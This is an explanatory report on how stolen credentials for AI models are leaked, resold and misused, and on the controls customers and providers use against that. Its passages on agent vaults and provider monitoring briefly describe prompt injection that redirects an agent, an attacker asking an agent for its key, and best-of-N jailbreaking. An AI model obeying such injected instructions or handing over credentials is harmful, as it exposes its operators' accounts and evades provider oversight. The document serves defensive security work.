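An audit of answers seldom shows that anyone stole a key, because the same model gives the same answers whether the operator pays for its accounts, collects free credits or uses stolen credentials. In the October audit, the operator of one relay disabled the testers' keys after the model refused a request on safety grounds. The operator may have wanted to protect its accounts from a ban, as a legitimate business would.

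The samples probably also miss much of the criminal trade. Wu and colleagues considered only relays that had an English interface and accepted credit cards or PayPal, which excluded those that took only cryptocurrency. The shadow APIs that were audited came from the code of published research. The largest audit covered 20 relays, and results can change within two weeks, so nobody can work out from these figures what share of the market sells real access.

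Planting a key gives more direct evidence of theft. Risky Bulletin's *Malicious LLM proxy routers found in the wild* describes researchers who deliberately leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups. Strangers used the key to consume 100 million tokens on GPT-5.4. The key worked only with OpenAI's own service, so these users certainly reached the real model.

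## Controls on credentials

The strangers who used the planted OpenAI key needed only a copy of it. Most controls on credentials either prevent leaks or make a leaked copy less useful. Each control works at a particular stage of a credential's life and often won't stop a thief who acts at a different stage.

### Sign-in for people

An employee's account can be more useful to an attacker than any single key, because whoever signs in may be able to create new keys. The US government's current sign-in rules are in the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One part, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, defines phishing resistance as a sign-in method's ability to keep secrets and valid codes from an impostor site without relying on the user's vigilance.

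One-time codes do not prevent phishing. If an employee follows a link to a fake login page and types in a password and a six-digit code, the attacker can pass both to the real site and get in, because nothing ties the code to the page where the employee typed it. NIST has stopped accepting phone prompts that ask users to compare two codes and approve the login, because attackers can send repeated prompts until an annoyed user approves one.

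WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys and many hardware security keys, selects the login secret by the website's verified domain name, so the device finds no matching secret to send to a fake page. Another method uses a certificate on the user's device to sign data unique to each connection. If an attacker relays the signature over a different connection, the server rejects it.

NIST requires services at the second of its three assurance levels to offer at least one phishing-resistant authentication method. An attacker can still phish an employee who keeps one-time codes as a fallback, so an organisation must disable those codes to get the full benefit.

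Phishing-resistant sign-in methods protect only the login. They don't stop an infostealer that copies the session cookie afterwards, or a contractor who logs in properly and then shares access with friends. The case for these methods rests on how the protocols work, and nobody seems to have published theft rates for AI accounts by sign-in method.

### Federation for programs

A program can't tap a security key, so developers have usually given it a stored API key instead. Workload identity federation replaces the stored key with a proof from the system the program runs on. Suppose a firm runs automated tests on GitHub, and the tests call an OpenAI model. An administrator first tells OpenAI to trust identity statements signed by GitHub, then writes a rule that links the firm's project to a service account. From there, according to OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* and OpenAI's *Configuring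 workload identity federation for GitHub Actions*, the process works like this:

1. GitHub gives the test job a signed statement that names the project and the version of the code.
2. The job sends the statement to OpenAI and names the service account it wants to use.
3. OpenAI checks GitHub's signature, the expiry time and the intended recipient, then compares the project with the administrator's rule.
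4. If exactly one rule matches, OpenAI returns an access token for that service account.
5. The job sends the token with its requests. When the token is about to expire, the job repeats the exchange with a valid statement.

OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* limits each token to one hour. A firm that uses this exchange keeps no OpenAI key in its code or GitHub settings, so nobody can leak one from there. Identity federation of this kind doesn't help a phone app that calls a model directly, because the app runs on phones the firm doesn't control and no identity system can verify it.

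Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes much the same exchange and warns that the exchange is only as strong as the identity provider that signs the proof. An attacker who controls that provider can get tokens without stealing anything from the AI company. A careless rule also weakens the exchange. OpenAI lets a rule end in a wildcard, so one rule can accept every project in a firm's GitHub organisation. Anyone who can run a job in the least protected of those projects could then get a token.

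All five of the large providers offer some form of keyless access for programs:

| Company | What it offers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed proofs exchanged for API tokens; in beta for its coding agent, Codex | Tokens last up to one hour and can't call administrative functions |
| Anthropic | Signed proofs exchanged for tokens to the whole Claude API | Tokens last one hour by default, and administrators can choose from one minute to 24 hours |
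| Google | Google Cloud accepts a short-lived identity token in place of a service account key | The customer has to set up the trust and the permissions |
| Microsoft | Azure gives programs it hosts a token without a stored secret | The program has to run on Azure |
| Amazon | AWS signs a token that states a program's identity, for use with outside services | The program needs an AWS role |

The entries for the three cloud companies describe general identity systems and come from Anthropic's *Connect a Google Cloud identity*, OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Microsoft Azure* and Anthropic's setup guide for AWS. Customers also use these systems to reach the AI models that the companies sell, so a program running on one of these clouds should rarely need a permanent key.

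Anthropic made federation generally available on 17 June 2026 (*Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, 2026). Ordinary API keys still work, so customers can move one program at a time, but old keys can also remain in place. If a program's settings still contain an API key, Anthropic's software uses the key and ignores the federation settings without warning. A firm can therefore believe it has stopped using keys when it hasn't. It needs to remove the key from every place the program runs, check which credential the program now uses, and revoke the old key.

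OpenAI's federated tokens cannot manage an organisation's settings, so a firm that automates this work still needs a permanent administrator key, which is the key it would least want exposed. Anthropic's federated tokens do cover administrative functions.

No public study compares thefts among customers who use federation with thefts among those who don't. The best evidence that federation reduces theft is indirect. Researchers found most of the exposed keys in code and website files, and a program that uses federation has no long-lived key to put there.

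### Narrower permissions

Under the principle of least privilege, a credential gets only the permissions it needs. The easiest step is to give each program its own key. If five programs share one key, a leak from any of them exposes everything the key can reach, and revoking the key stops all five.

Federation doesn't narrow permissions by itself. At OpenAI, an administrator can list the permissions a federated token carries, but if the list is empty, the token gets everything the service account's roles allow. Anthropic's default scope gives a token the same access as an ordinary key for that workspace. Someone who steals such a token can do the same things as someone who steals a key, but for less time.

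Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that each token carry only the scope its task needs and name its intended service, and that all other services reject it. They likewise recommend that each key a provider uses to sign tokens cover the smallest reasonable group, such as a single tenant. That rule would have contained both the government email theft and the Cosmos DB flaw.

The incidents at xAI and METR come closest to testing least privilege for AI models. Both involved one employee's mistake. The xAI key gave access to dozens of private models, while METR had limited its researcher to public ones. Two cases can't establish how much least privilege helps on average, but the difference between them is what one would expect if it does help.

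Limiting which models a credential can reach matters most after a company gains approval for a restricted model. The company can put that model behind a separate workspace or an internal proxy like METR's, so that its older keys don't gain access too. The people who are supposed to use the model still have access, and any of them could leak a credential that reaches it.

Customers can also limit where requests come from. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* describes a setting that rejects requests from network addresses outside the customer's list, even if the requests carry a valid key. A relay with a stolen key would have to send its traffic through one of the listed addresses. The list can cover a whole organisation or one project. A project's own list replaces the organisation's, even if it is less strict.

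The list applies only to API requests, so a thief with an owner's password could sign in to the website from anywhere and change the list. A list would not have fully protected METR either, because METR would have had to allow the rented server's address for the researcher's agents to work, and the attacker had a login on that server.

### Vaults and AI agents

A vault stores credentials centrally and controls which programs may use them. Many vaults pass the credential to the program, which can then leak it. The risk is greater with AI agents, because whatever an agent reads can end up in its conversation history, logs, long-term memory and the code it writes. In March, METR's attacker asked an agent for its key.

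Kenney and colleagues tested a vault, made by their own company, that never gives the agent a credential. The agent sees only a list of names, such as "GitHub", and asks to send a request through one of them. Software outside the agent's sandbox (the closed environment where its code runs) adds the credential to the outgoing request, but only if the request is going to the address registered for that name.

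On 27 September 2026 the team ran two experiments inside the sandbox. One could use a stored credential for GitHub, and the other a credential for FRED, a database of economic statistics. The team wrote down the expected result of each of 16 security checks before running them, and all 16 results matched.

In the GitHub experiment, a request that needed a login succeeded although the code that sent it contained no credential. The team then found no credentials in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, where programs often keep settings, or in 12 file locations where credentials are usually stored. Three outside services that send back whatever they receive returned no credential, and OpenAI's API replied that the request had none. The sandbox also couldn't reach the addresses where programs on Amazon's and Google's clouds can normally get a cloud identity.

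The FRED connection failed because someone had configured the vault to send the key in a part of the request that FRED doesn't check, so FRED returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues counted this as a functional failure rather than a security failure, which is fair, since nothing leaked. But only the GitHub credential was shown to work while staying hidden. The absence of leaks in the FRED experiment is weaker evidence because, without a successful request, there is no proof that the vault was supplying a usable key.

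The experiments also didn't include an attacker. The team didn't test what happens if a website redirects the request, someone takes over an approved destination, or one tenant tries to use another's stored credentials. The product's maker ran sixteen checks, which are enough to show that the basic design works, but not that it would survive a determined attack.

Kenney and colleagues also scored several threats before and after adding the vault, using their own judgement rather than measurements. They calculated each score by multiplying likelihood by impact, both rated from 1 to 5.

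| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| An agent's code finds a credential | 20 | 4 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Hidden instructions in a document redirect the agent | 25 | 12 |
| The credential has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

The last two threats keep the highest scores because an attacker who controls the agent doesn't need to see the key. If the GitHub credential can delete projects, the attacker can tell the agent to delete one, and the vault will add the credential as usual. Kenney and colleagues recommend a separate check on each action, outside the model, and human approval for steps such as deletion or expensive calls. A vault at METR would have stopped the attacker from taking the key, but not from sending requests through the researcher's agents.

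Federation is another way to avoid giving keys to agents. Anthropic lets Claude identify itself to a customer's cloud or gateway with a short-lived signed token, and the customer's system controls what the agent may do. Official guidance is less advanced, as NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a draft concept paper.

### Tokens that work on one machine

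Sender-bound tokens, unlike tokens protected only by a vault, stay protected after someone copies them from a log or a browser. The server ties each one to a private key that stays on the client's machine, so a thief with only the token can't prove possession of the key. With mutual TLS, the client gives this proof when it opens the encrypted connection. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), it signs a small message for each request.

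OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* explains how a customer can require a client certificate as well as the usual key or token, so a copied key won't work without the certificate. xAI's *mTLS Authentication* describes a similar feature for business customers who ask for it.

OpenAI checks the certificate and the token separately, without tying one to the other. Suppose a firm has a billing program and a research program, each with an accepted certificate in the same project. An intruder who controls the billing program and copies the research program's token could use that token with the billing program's certificate. An outsider with only the token would be refused access. The firm can reduce this risk by filtering which certificates OpenAI accepts, but the token still isn't bound to one client.

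OpenAI also doesn't check whether the issuer has revoked a certificate, so a thief who copies both the certificate and its private key can use them until the certificate expires or the customer changes its trust settings. If the private key is stored in an ordinary file next to the API key, an infostealer would take both.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe an emerging technique for protecting human users' login sessions, called device-bound session credentials. The browser ties each session to a key in the device's secure hardware, so a copied cookie should not work on another device. If providers and browsers adopted the technique widely, it would greatly reduce the value of the cookie bundles that infostealers collect. It would not stop malware that sends requests from the victim's own computer, or affect accounts that resellers open under false names.

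### After a key leaks

Deleting a leaked key from a web page or code file leaves every other copy working, because the provider checks keys against its own records. Revoking the key changes the record, so all copies stop working at once.

Secret scanning works best before publication, when there are no public copies of the secret to remove. A firm needs to scan the finished site as well as the source code, because Demir and colleagues found that 62% of the website exposures in JavaScript appeared only in the compiled files of the live site.

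A warning sent after a key is published works only if someone reads it, and the xAI key kept working for almost two months after the warning. Automatic revocation avoids this delay. According to Demir and colleagues, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure respond to publicly exposed keys by disabling them, notifying the owner, or both. If xAI had automatically disabled its key, the leak would probably have ended in early March 2025. These responses miss some keys, since Demir and colleagues also found working Azure keys on public websites.

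Rotation, the routine replacement of keys, helps when nobody notices a leak. If a firm replaces its keys every 90 days, a key that leaks at a random moment works for another 45 days on average and 90 at most, whereas forgotten keys often stay live for more than a year. Rotation does not help against a thief who starts within minutes, or when the process that distributes the keys leaks them. For example, a website whose software publishes a private setting will publish the new key too.

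NIST forbids routine password changes but requires a change if there is evidence of compromise. It does recommend routinely replacing the keys that sign tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend replacing a key at least every 30 days if it serves many tenants, every three months if it serves one, and every year if it serves an organisation's own system. A stolen signing key lets an attacker make new tokens at will, so the most widely shared keys should be replaced most often.

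These figures come from a draft for US government systems and their cloud suppliers. Galluzzo and Regenscheid took comments on it until 30 January 2026, and a final version doesn't seem to have appeared. The draft covers signed tokens, such as those used in federation, but not ordinary API keys.

### Three weeks or one hour

A thief can use a stolen credential until it stops working. If the owner revokes a permanent key three weeks after the theft, the thief has had 504 hours to use it. A one-hour token gives the thief at most one hour, and an average of 30 minutes if the theft happens at a random moment in the token's life.

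METR lost about $600,000 in credits over three weeks, or roughly $1,200 an hour. At that rate, a thief with a single copied one-hour token would have used at most about $1,200. Another thief ran up nearly $1 million in under eight hours, or about $125,000 an hour, so even a one-hour token can be expensive without a spending cap. An hour is also long enough to ask a restricted model for an exploit.

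A one-hour expiry does not end the access of an attacker who controls the machine that renews the token. Anthropic's software starts a new exchange two minutes before the token expires, or every 58 minutes. Over three weeks, the machine would collect about 520 tokens, each in return for genuine proof of where it runs, and the attacker could use all of them.

| Situation | Window of misuse |
|---|---|
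| Permanent key, revoked after three weeks | 504 hours |
| One-hour token, copied once | Up to 1 hour |
| One-hour tokens, attacker on the machine for three weeks | 504 hours, plus up to 1 hour after the owner cuts off renewal |

This probably would have happened at METR, where the attacker left a login credential on the server to get back in. Federation would still have made the clean-up easier. Once METR had shut down the server and removed its permission to renew tokens, any copied token would have expired within the hour. Because the keys were permanent, METR had to find and replace every one on the server.

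A thief might also copy the signed proof and exchange it for a token elsewhere. OpenAI's tokens expire no later than the proof, so a proof with an hour left gives at most an hour of access. Anthropic's tokens can last up to twice the proof's remaining life, within the customer's limit. If that limit is one hour, a thief who exchanged the same proof after 30 minutes would get a token for another full hour, so access could last 90 minutes. This allowance could matter more where proofs last much longer.

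### Outages, friction and concentrated keys

Each of these controls can lock out the firm that uses it. If a firm revokes an old key before all its programs have the new one, the programs it missed will stop working. OpenAI and NIST both recommend an overlap period during which both the old and new certificates or signing keys work. This prevents the outage but gives a thief more time to use the old one. When someone is already misusing a key, it usually makes more sense to revoke it immediately and accept the outage.

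Federation removes one cause of outages but adds another, because the program now depends on both an identity provider and a token exchange. Anthropic's software keeps using its current token if an early renewal fails, but reports an error if it still has no new one 30 seconds before expiry. In the worst case, a failure of about 90 seconds is enough to interrupt a program that would have kept running with a permanent key.

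Network limits and certificates are hardest on people whose work changes often. A researcher who rents a new server for a weekend experiment has to get its address onto the allowlist, and changes to OpenAI's allowlist can take up to 15 minutes to apply. A security review before publishing an app, which METR now requires, may take much longer. If approved routes are too slow, some researchers will probably use personal servers and old keys instead, and the organisation will know less about where its credentials are. Limits that apply only to sensitive models cause fewer delays, because most experiments don't need those models.

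Vaults and gateways reduce the number of copies of credentials by storing all the originals in one place, which is why the OpenCode break-in and the LiteLLM flaws were so serious. If a gateway used federation, an intruder could steal only short-lived tokens, but could continue to renew them while still inside.

Authenticating with signed proofs of identity is harder for a service like OpenCode Console, which acts for many separate customers. OpenAI accepts these proofs only from the identity providers in its setup guides, so an outside service can't issue its own. Each customer can still create a separate key for the service that can only call models and has a low spending cap. A break-in at the service would then expose only that key, and the customer could revoke it without disrupting anything else.

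## Controls at the provider: permission checks, monitoring and revocation

Even careful customers will lose some credentials, so a provider has to assume that thieves hold some valid ones. The provider can limit what each credential can access, monitor its use, and revoke it.

### Checking every request

The provider's server has to check whether a tenant may use a restricted model. It must identify the tenant from the credential, because a thief can write anything in the rest of the request.

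With this check on every route, a model's name can be public. OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* gives the exact identifier for models with relaxed cybersecurity safeguards and says that using it requires separate approval. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* says that a request from outside the approved workspace gets a "not found" error. A mistyped model name can produce the same error, so someone who guesses a name doesn't learn whether the model exists.

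OpenAI requires several checks before a customer can use GPT-6 Cyber, a model it trained for security work. The customer's organisation needs approval for the higher of two access tiers and then for the model itself. An owner of the organisation must switch on access for a specific project other than the default one. Requests must come from an approved network address and name the access tier. Naming the tier prevents accidents but not theft, because a thief can fill in the field too.

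These project switches mostly prevent old keys from gaining new powers when a company is approved, because a forgotten key from another project gets no new access. But if an administrator switches on access for an existing project, that project's old keys may gain it too. OpenAI tells administrators to create a new key or refresh the project's credentials after the change, but doesn't say what happens to the old keys, so it is safer to create a new project with new keys.

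OpenAI also warns that its list of available models may leave out a restricted model that works when someone requests it directly. Researchers who use such lists to check which models an exposed key can access could therefore miss the restricted ones, which matter most.

A server's permission checks can give the wrong result if its list of approved accounts is wrong. In 2026 OpenAI removed Daybreak access from some individual accounts after correcting what it called a technical issue in its verification process. OpenAI didn't say how many accounts were affected or whether any belonged to people it should have turned down.

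### Who gets approved

The best-documented access programmes cover cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Cyber, which the company's programme restricts, with GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it was built on. In an internal test made up of requests for advanced attack techniques, GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2.0% for users in the programme's lower tier, Daybreak Blue.

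For requests like these, a stolen Blue credential is hardly more useful to a thief than an ordinary one, but a stolen credential for the higher tier, Daybreak Red, is far more useful. The test counts how often a model responds and doesn't measure how well its answers work. On one benchmark for turning a browser flaw into a full exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did best in the standard setting, so a thief with a Red credential mostly gains a model that doesn't refuse.

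Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models. Defense Access is for security teams and individual researchers. Red Team Access is for teams that attack systems with the owner's permission, and Specialized Access is for those who test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers.

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs further proof, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a vulnerability. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications together with the US government. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, and an impostor would presumably try for that access first.

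The identity check creates its own security risk. According to Anthropic, a company called Persona collects and holds the applicant's ID and selfie. This keeps the documents off Anthropic's systems but makes Persona an attractive target for data theft.

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can apply for | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Where an organisation's approval applies | Chosen workspaces or roles; every user on a Team plan | Chosen projects, users and groups |
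| After approval | Off until an administrator assigns it, except on individual and Team plans | Off until someone enables it |
| Maximum users | 75 for Red Team, 25 for Specialized | None listed |
| Sign-in | Phishing-resistant for the two higher tiers, and for Defense from 15 December 2026 | Physical security key for individuals; separate rules for organisations |
| API keys | Seven-day keys for Defense until 15 December 2026, then none; none in the higher tiers | Allowed, but only from approved addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |

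Both companies approve people or organisations rather than individual keys, and a key benefits from that approval only if it belongs to an approved workspace or project. Anthropic is also removing long-lived keys from the programme, so software will have to use short-lived tokens. The Team plan is the weak spot in this scheme because approval covers all of its users and a thief needs only one of their accounts.

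Anthropic can enforce some of these rules in software. Its console keeps a workspace inactive until it meets requirements such as having API keys turned off. For other requirements, including background checks and company-controlled devices, Anthropic relies on the applicant's word. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a similar approach. Individuals had to turn on OpenAI's strongest account protection to use the most permissive models, while an organisation could instead attest that its single sign-on was phishing-resistant. A company that wants the model has a reason to overstate its security. Its promise gives the provider grounds to withdraw access later but doesn't prevent a theft.

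### Contractors, vendors and evaluators

Even a short list of approved companies can give many people access. Fortune reported that 40 companies had access to Mythos Preview. If each had admitted 75 people, the current limit for Red Team Access, 3,000 people could have used the model, not counting anyone who worked for Anthropic or its vendors.

Anthropic's programme doesn't let a company share its approval with outside testers, so the testing firm should apply for its own. In the two higher tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team named in its application, who must all meet the same security requirements. A firm that wants to use Claude in security work for clients needs a further approval. In the standard arrangement for such work, clients receive finished reports that the firm's staff have reviewed, and never send prompts themselves.

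OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling access or passing it on through a relay. Its separate partner programme lets security firms use the restricted models for clients, with safeguards that OpenAI varies depending on the work.

These rules bind customers. The people who used Mythos Preview reportedly gained access through a vendor that worked for Anthropic, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published comparable rules for its own vendors. Under reasonable rules, each contractor would have a separate identity, permission to use only the models the job requires, and the same sign-in and device checks as an employee. Separate identities let the provider cut off one person without stopping everyone else's work, and see from the logs whose login an intruder used. Access should also end automatically with the contract, because the provider may never hear that someone has left the vendor.

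Evaluators are a harder case because their work often requires unreleased models, or models with the safeguards off. METR says its staff can sign in to its central identity system only with FIDO2, the family of standards behind security keys and passkeys, and that most services accept logins only from devices it has approved in advance. Staff refer to each non-public model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. An intruder who reads METR's internal chat would therefore have trouble working out which developer's model METR was testing.

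In March the attacker avoided most of these controls by finding a researcher's personal server. METR afterwards clarified that its rules on putting credentials on outside machines apply to contractors as well as employees, and set up monitoring for unusual use of its API keys.

### What an hour's delay costs

When a thief wants free use of a model, the cost of a delay depends on how fast the thief spends. The rate was about $125,000 an hour in the $1 million case that Google reported, but only about $1,200 an hour at METR.

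If each victim had set a hard spending limit of $50,000 on the key, and nobody else was using it, the limit would have stopped the faster thief after 24 minutes and saved $950,000. At METR, it would have taken 42 hours to trigger and saved $550,000. If there had been no limit, but hourly alerts had gone out and someone had revoked the key within an hour of seeing one, either thief would have had at most two hours of access.

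| | Victim in Google's report | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | About $1 million | About $600,000 |
| Loss with a $50,000 limit | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Loss if someone revokes the key after two hours | $250,000 | $2,400 |
| Loss if someone revokes the key after 24 hours | About $1 million | $29,000 |

A limit works better than an alert when a thief spends quickly, while an alert works better when the thief spends slowly, if it goes off. At a company that had never used AI, $125,000 in an hour would be obvious. METR regularly ran huge evaluations, so an extra $1,200 an hour might have looked like normal variation, and an alert set at $5,000 an hour would not have gone off at any point in the three weeks.

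Someone also has to respond to the alerts. METR's automated system escalates any alert that staff haven't resolved within 12 hours. That is fast enough to respond to a thief like the one in March, but the thief who took $1 million finished in eight hours.

Limits can also take effect late, because a provider has to add up usage before enforcing them. If the totals lag by 15 minutes, the fast thief exceeds the limit by about $31,000 and the slow one by $300. IBM's podcast *Security Intelligence* mentions bills from stolen keys that exceeded usage caps, though its summary doesn't explain how.

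Small companies probably gain most from a spending limit. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, identifies the people behind a widely shared Reddit post as a team of three developers in Mexico. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) puts their bill at $82,314.44 for roughly two days. At that rate, about $1,700 an hour, a $500 limit would have stopped the thief in under 20 minutes. That limit is nearly three times the team's usual monthly spending of $180, so it would have left enough room for their normal work.

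When a thief uses up a hard limit, the company's own product stops working too. Companies with paying customers therefore tend to want generous limits, which protect them less. A thief who has taken over an administrator's account may also raise the limit or switch on a service that has none. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant's advice starts with watching for changes to AI accounts and services. An alert when someone turns on a model service can arrive before the first charge.

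### Thieves who spend almost nothing

Cost controls do little to protect a restricted model. At Mythos 5.2's price, 20 answers of 5,000 tokens each cost only $4 in output. No sensible spending alert would be triggered by that amount, though one of the answers might be a working exploit.

The provider can look for other changes. A key that has only been used with a cheap model may suddenly be used to request the most capable one. A program that summarises insurance claims may start sending questions about browser flaws. Relay traffic should look odd because one account carries many strangers' conversations, in several languages and on unrelated subjects. The tiny requests that thieves use to test keys might also stand out on an account that normally sends long documents.

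Location is a useful signal, but attackers can easily disguise it. Help Net Security describes an attacker who registered a web domain resembling one of the victim's internal hosts and used it to feed the victim's AI access into a resale service. The domain name would have looked familiar to anyone skimming the logs.

None of these signs proves theft. Suppose a provider has a million active keys, thieves hold 1,000 of them, and a detector catches 90% of the stolen keys while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 900 stolen keys and 9,990 legitimate ones, so only about 8% of its alerts are correct. Revoking every flagged key would cut off nearly 10,000 legitimate customers.

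The same detector is much more useful on a restricted model. With 3,000 approved users and three stolen accounts, it would produce about 33 alerts. The share of correct alerts would still be about 8%, but a few employees could phone all 33 users in a day. This supports IANS's published criticism of Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview. A small user list also makes other checks practical, such as asking users to confirm any login from a new device, which would annoy ordinary customers if applied to a model with millions of them.

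Providers of public models act on so many accounts that they can rarely phone the customers involved. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, or nearly 7,900 a day (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). That total covers many kinds of violations, so it doesn't show how many accounts were stolen.

### Withdrawing access

A provider that suspects theft can revoke the key or withdraw the tenant's entitlement to the restricted model. Revoking the key is enough if the thief has only the key. Withdrawing the entitlement also works against a thief who controls an administrator's account and keeps making new keys, because the server will reject requests for the model from any of the tenant's keys.

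Suspending only the account's access to restricted models is also milder for the customer, whose ordinary programs continue to run on public models during the investigation. A mistaken suspicion therefore does much less harm, so a provider can reasonably take this step on evidence too weak to justify shutting down the whole account. If the intruder is also running up a bill or reading files, however, the provider or the customer still has to revoke the keys and remove the intruder from the account.

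Anthropic's user limits also provide a crude way to detect unauthorised accounts. If an organisation exceeds its limit for Red Team or Specialized Access, all of its workspaces lose that access until it is back within the limit. An intruder who adds an account to a full team therefore locks everyone out, which will prompt questions. If the team is using only 40 of its 75 places, the extra account causes no disruption and may go unnoticed. Detection would work better if each customer's limit matched the number of people it planned to admit.

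### Monitoring when customers forbid storage

Much of this detection depends on records of earlier requests, but customers such as banks, hospitals and law firms often want zero data retention because they handle other people's confidential information.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* uses best-of-N jailbreaking to illustrate what a provider misses if it doesn't store requests. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. A system that examines each request separately can't detect the pattern. Stolen credentials pose the same difficulty, because the provider can't notice that a customer's requests have changed if it hasn't kept the earlier ones.

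Anthropic responded with the 30-day retention rule it introduced in June. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may read them in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated system has flagged something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Many regulated companies still couldn't accept the rule, because they would have had to add Anthropic to the list of companies that store their clients' data.

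In September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how it is meant to work:

1. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, including signs of stolen or leaked credentials.
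3. When they flag something, the alert goes to the customer.
4. The customer's own staff decide whether it is a real problem. No Anthropic employee has to read the conversation.

This division of work is sensible for stolen credentials, because the customer usually knows whether an employee is travelling or has started a new project, while the provider could only guess. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer also has to staff the alert queue. A bank has people on duty at night who can respond, but a smaller firm may not look at a weekend alert until Monday.

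The design is weaker when an intruder has compromised the customer's systems or the customer is misusing the model. An intruder who controls the cloud account where the logs are stored might be able to delete them or hide the alerts. If the customer is misusing the model, the alerts go to the people responsible. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement what it would do if a customer ignored a serious alert. Nor does it explain how it would link the parts of an attack spread across several customers when each holds its own logs, although it gives attacks across many accounts as a main reason for storing data. It has published no figures on how many thefts the system catches.

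The system was also still not generally available in early December. Until it is ready, eligible customers may use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Organisations with that exemption can also use the Cyber Verification Program without retention for internal work. Amazon's hosted-model service, Bedrock, doesn't yet support the human review that the programme normally requires, so for now it offers the programme only to organisations exempt from retention. Some of the customers with the fewest cyber safeguards therefore also have the least recorded traffic. Anthropic has presumably judged these organisations trustworthy, but a thief with one of their credentials would benefit from the same exemption.

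The Stack reported that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August. Customers with zero data retention must now set up Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

### Legal duties and who pays

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Its security commitment covers unauthorised access as well as model theft, so it can be read to include unauthorised use of a hosted model. Most of its detailed measures, though, are for protecting the weights of unreleased models, for example by tracking every copy, encrypting it, and restricting which people and programs can reach it. Limiting API access to vetted users appears only as an example of a safety measure that a developer might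 choose.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Large developers must publish an account of how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. These incidents include unauthorised access to weights that results in death or injury. Unauthorised use of a hosted model isn't reportable by itself, but could become so if someone used the model to cause a catastrophe. A group of outsiders who used Mythos Preview to build websites would not meet that condition.

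Both sets of rules therefore do more to prevent theft of weights than unauthorised use of models. This focus made more sense when the main worry was that someone would steal a model and remove its safeguards. Developers now sell versions with some safeguards already removed, so a thief with the right login can get the same help without stealing any weights. A duty to report serious unauthorised use of a restricted model would fill part of the gap and give outsiders a first idea of how often such use occurs.

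Privacy law already covers some leaks of other customers' data. In the EU, the organisation responsible for personal data generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator after discovering a breach.

Who pays for stolen use depends mainly on the contract, and the standard terms favour the provider. Amazon's customer agreement, for example, has long made customers responsible for activity under their accounts, even if they didn't authorise it, unless Amazon's breach of the agreement caused it. Victims can ask for a refund but usually can't count on one. By March, the Mexican developers had tried to negotiate with Google and received no adjustment. OpenAI, by contrast, refunded the stolen use after the OpenCode breach.

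US law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, so banks have a strong reason to catch fraud quickly. There seems to be no comparable rule for API keys. The provider is often better placed than a small customer to notice a 455-fold jump in spending, and it can disable the key within seconds, yet the customer owes the money. If providers had to absorb losses above some multiple of a customer's normal bill, they would have more reason to act. Such a rule would also make some customers more careless with their keys and invite false claims of theft, so a workable version would probably leave the customer with part of the loss.
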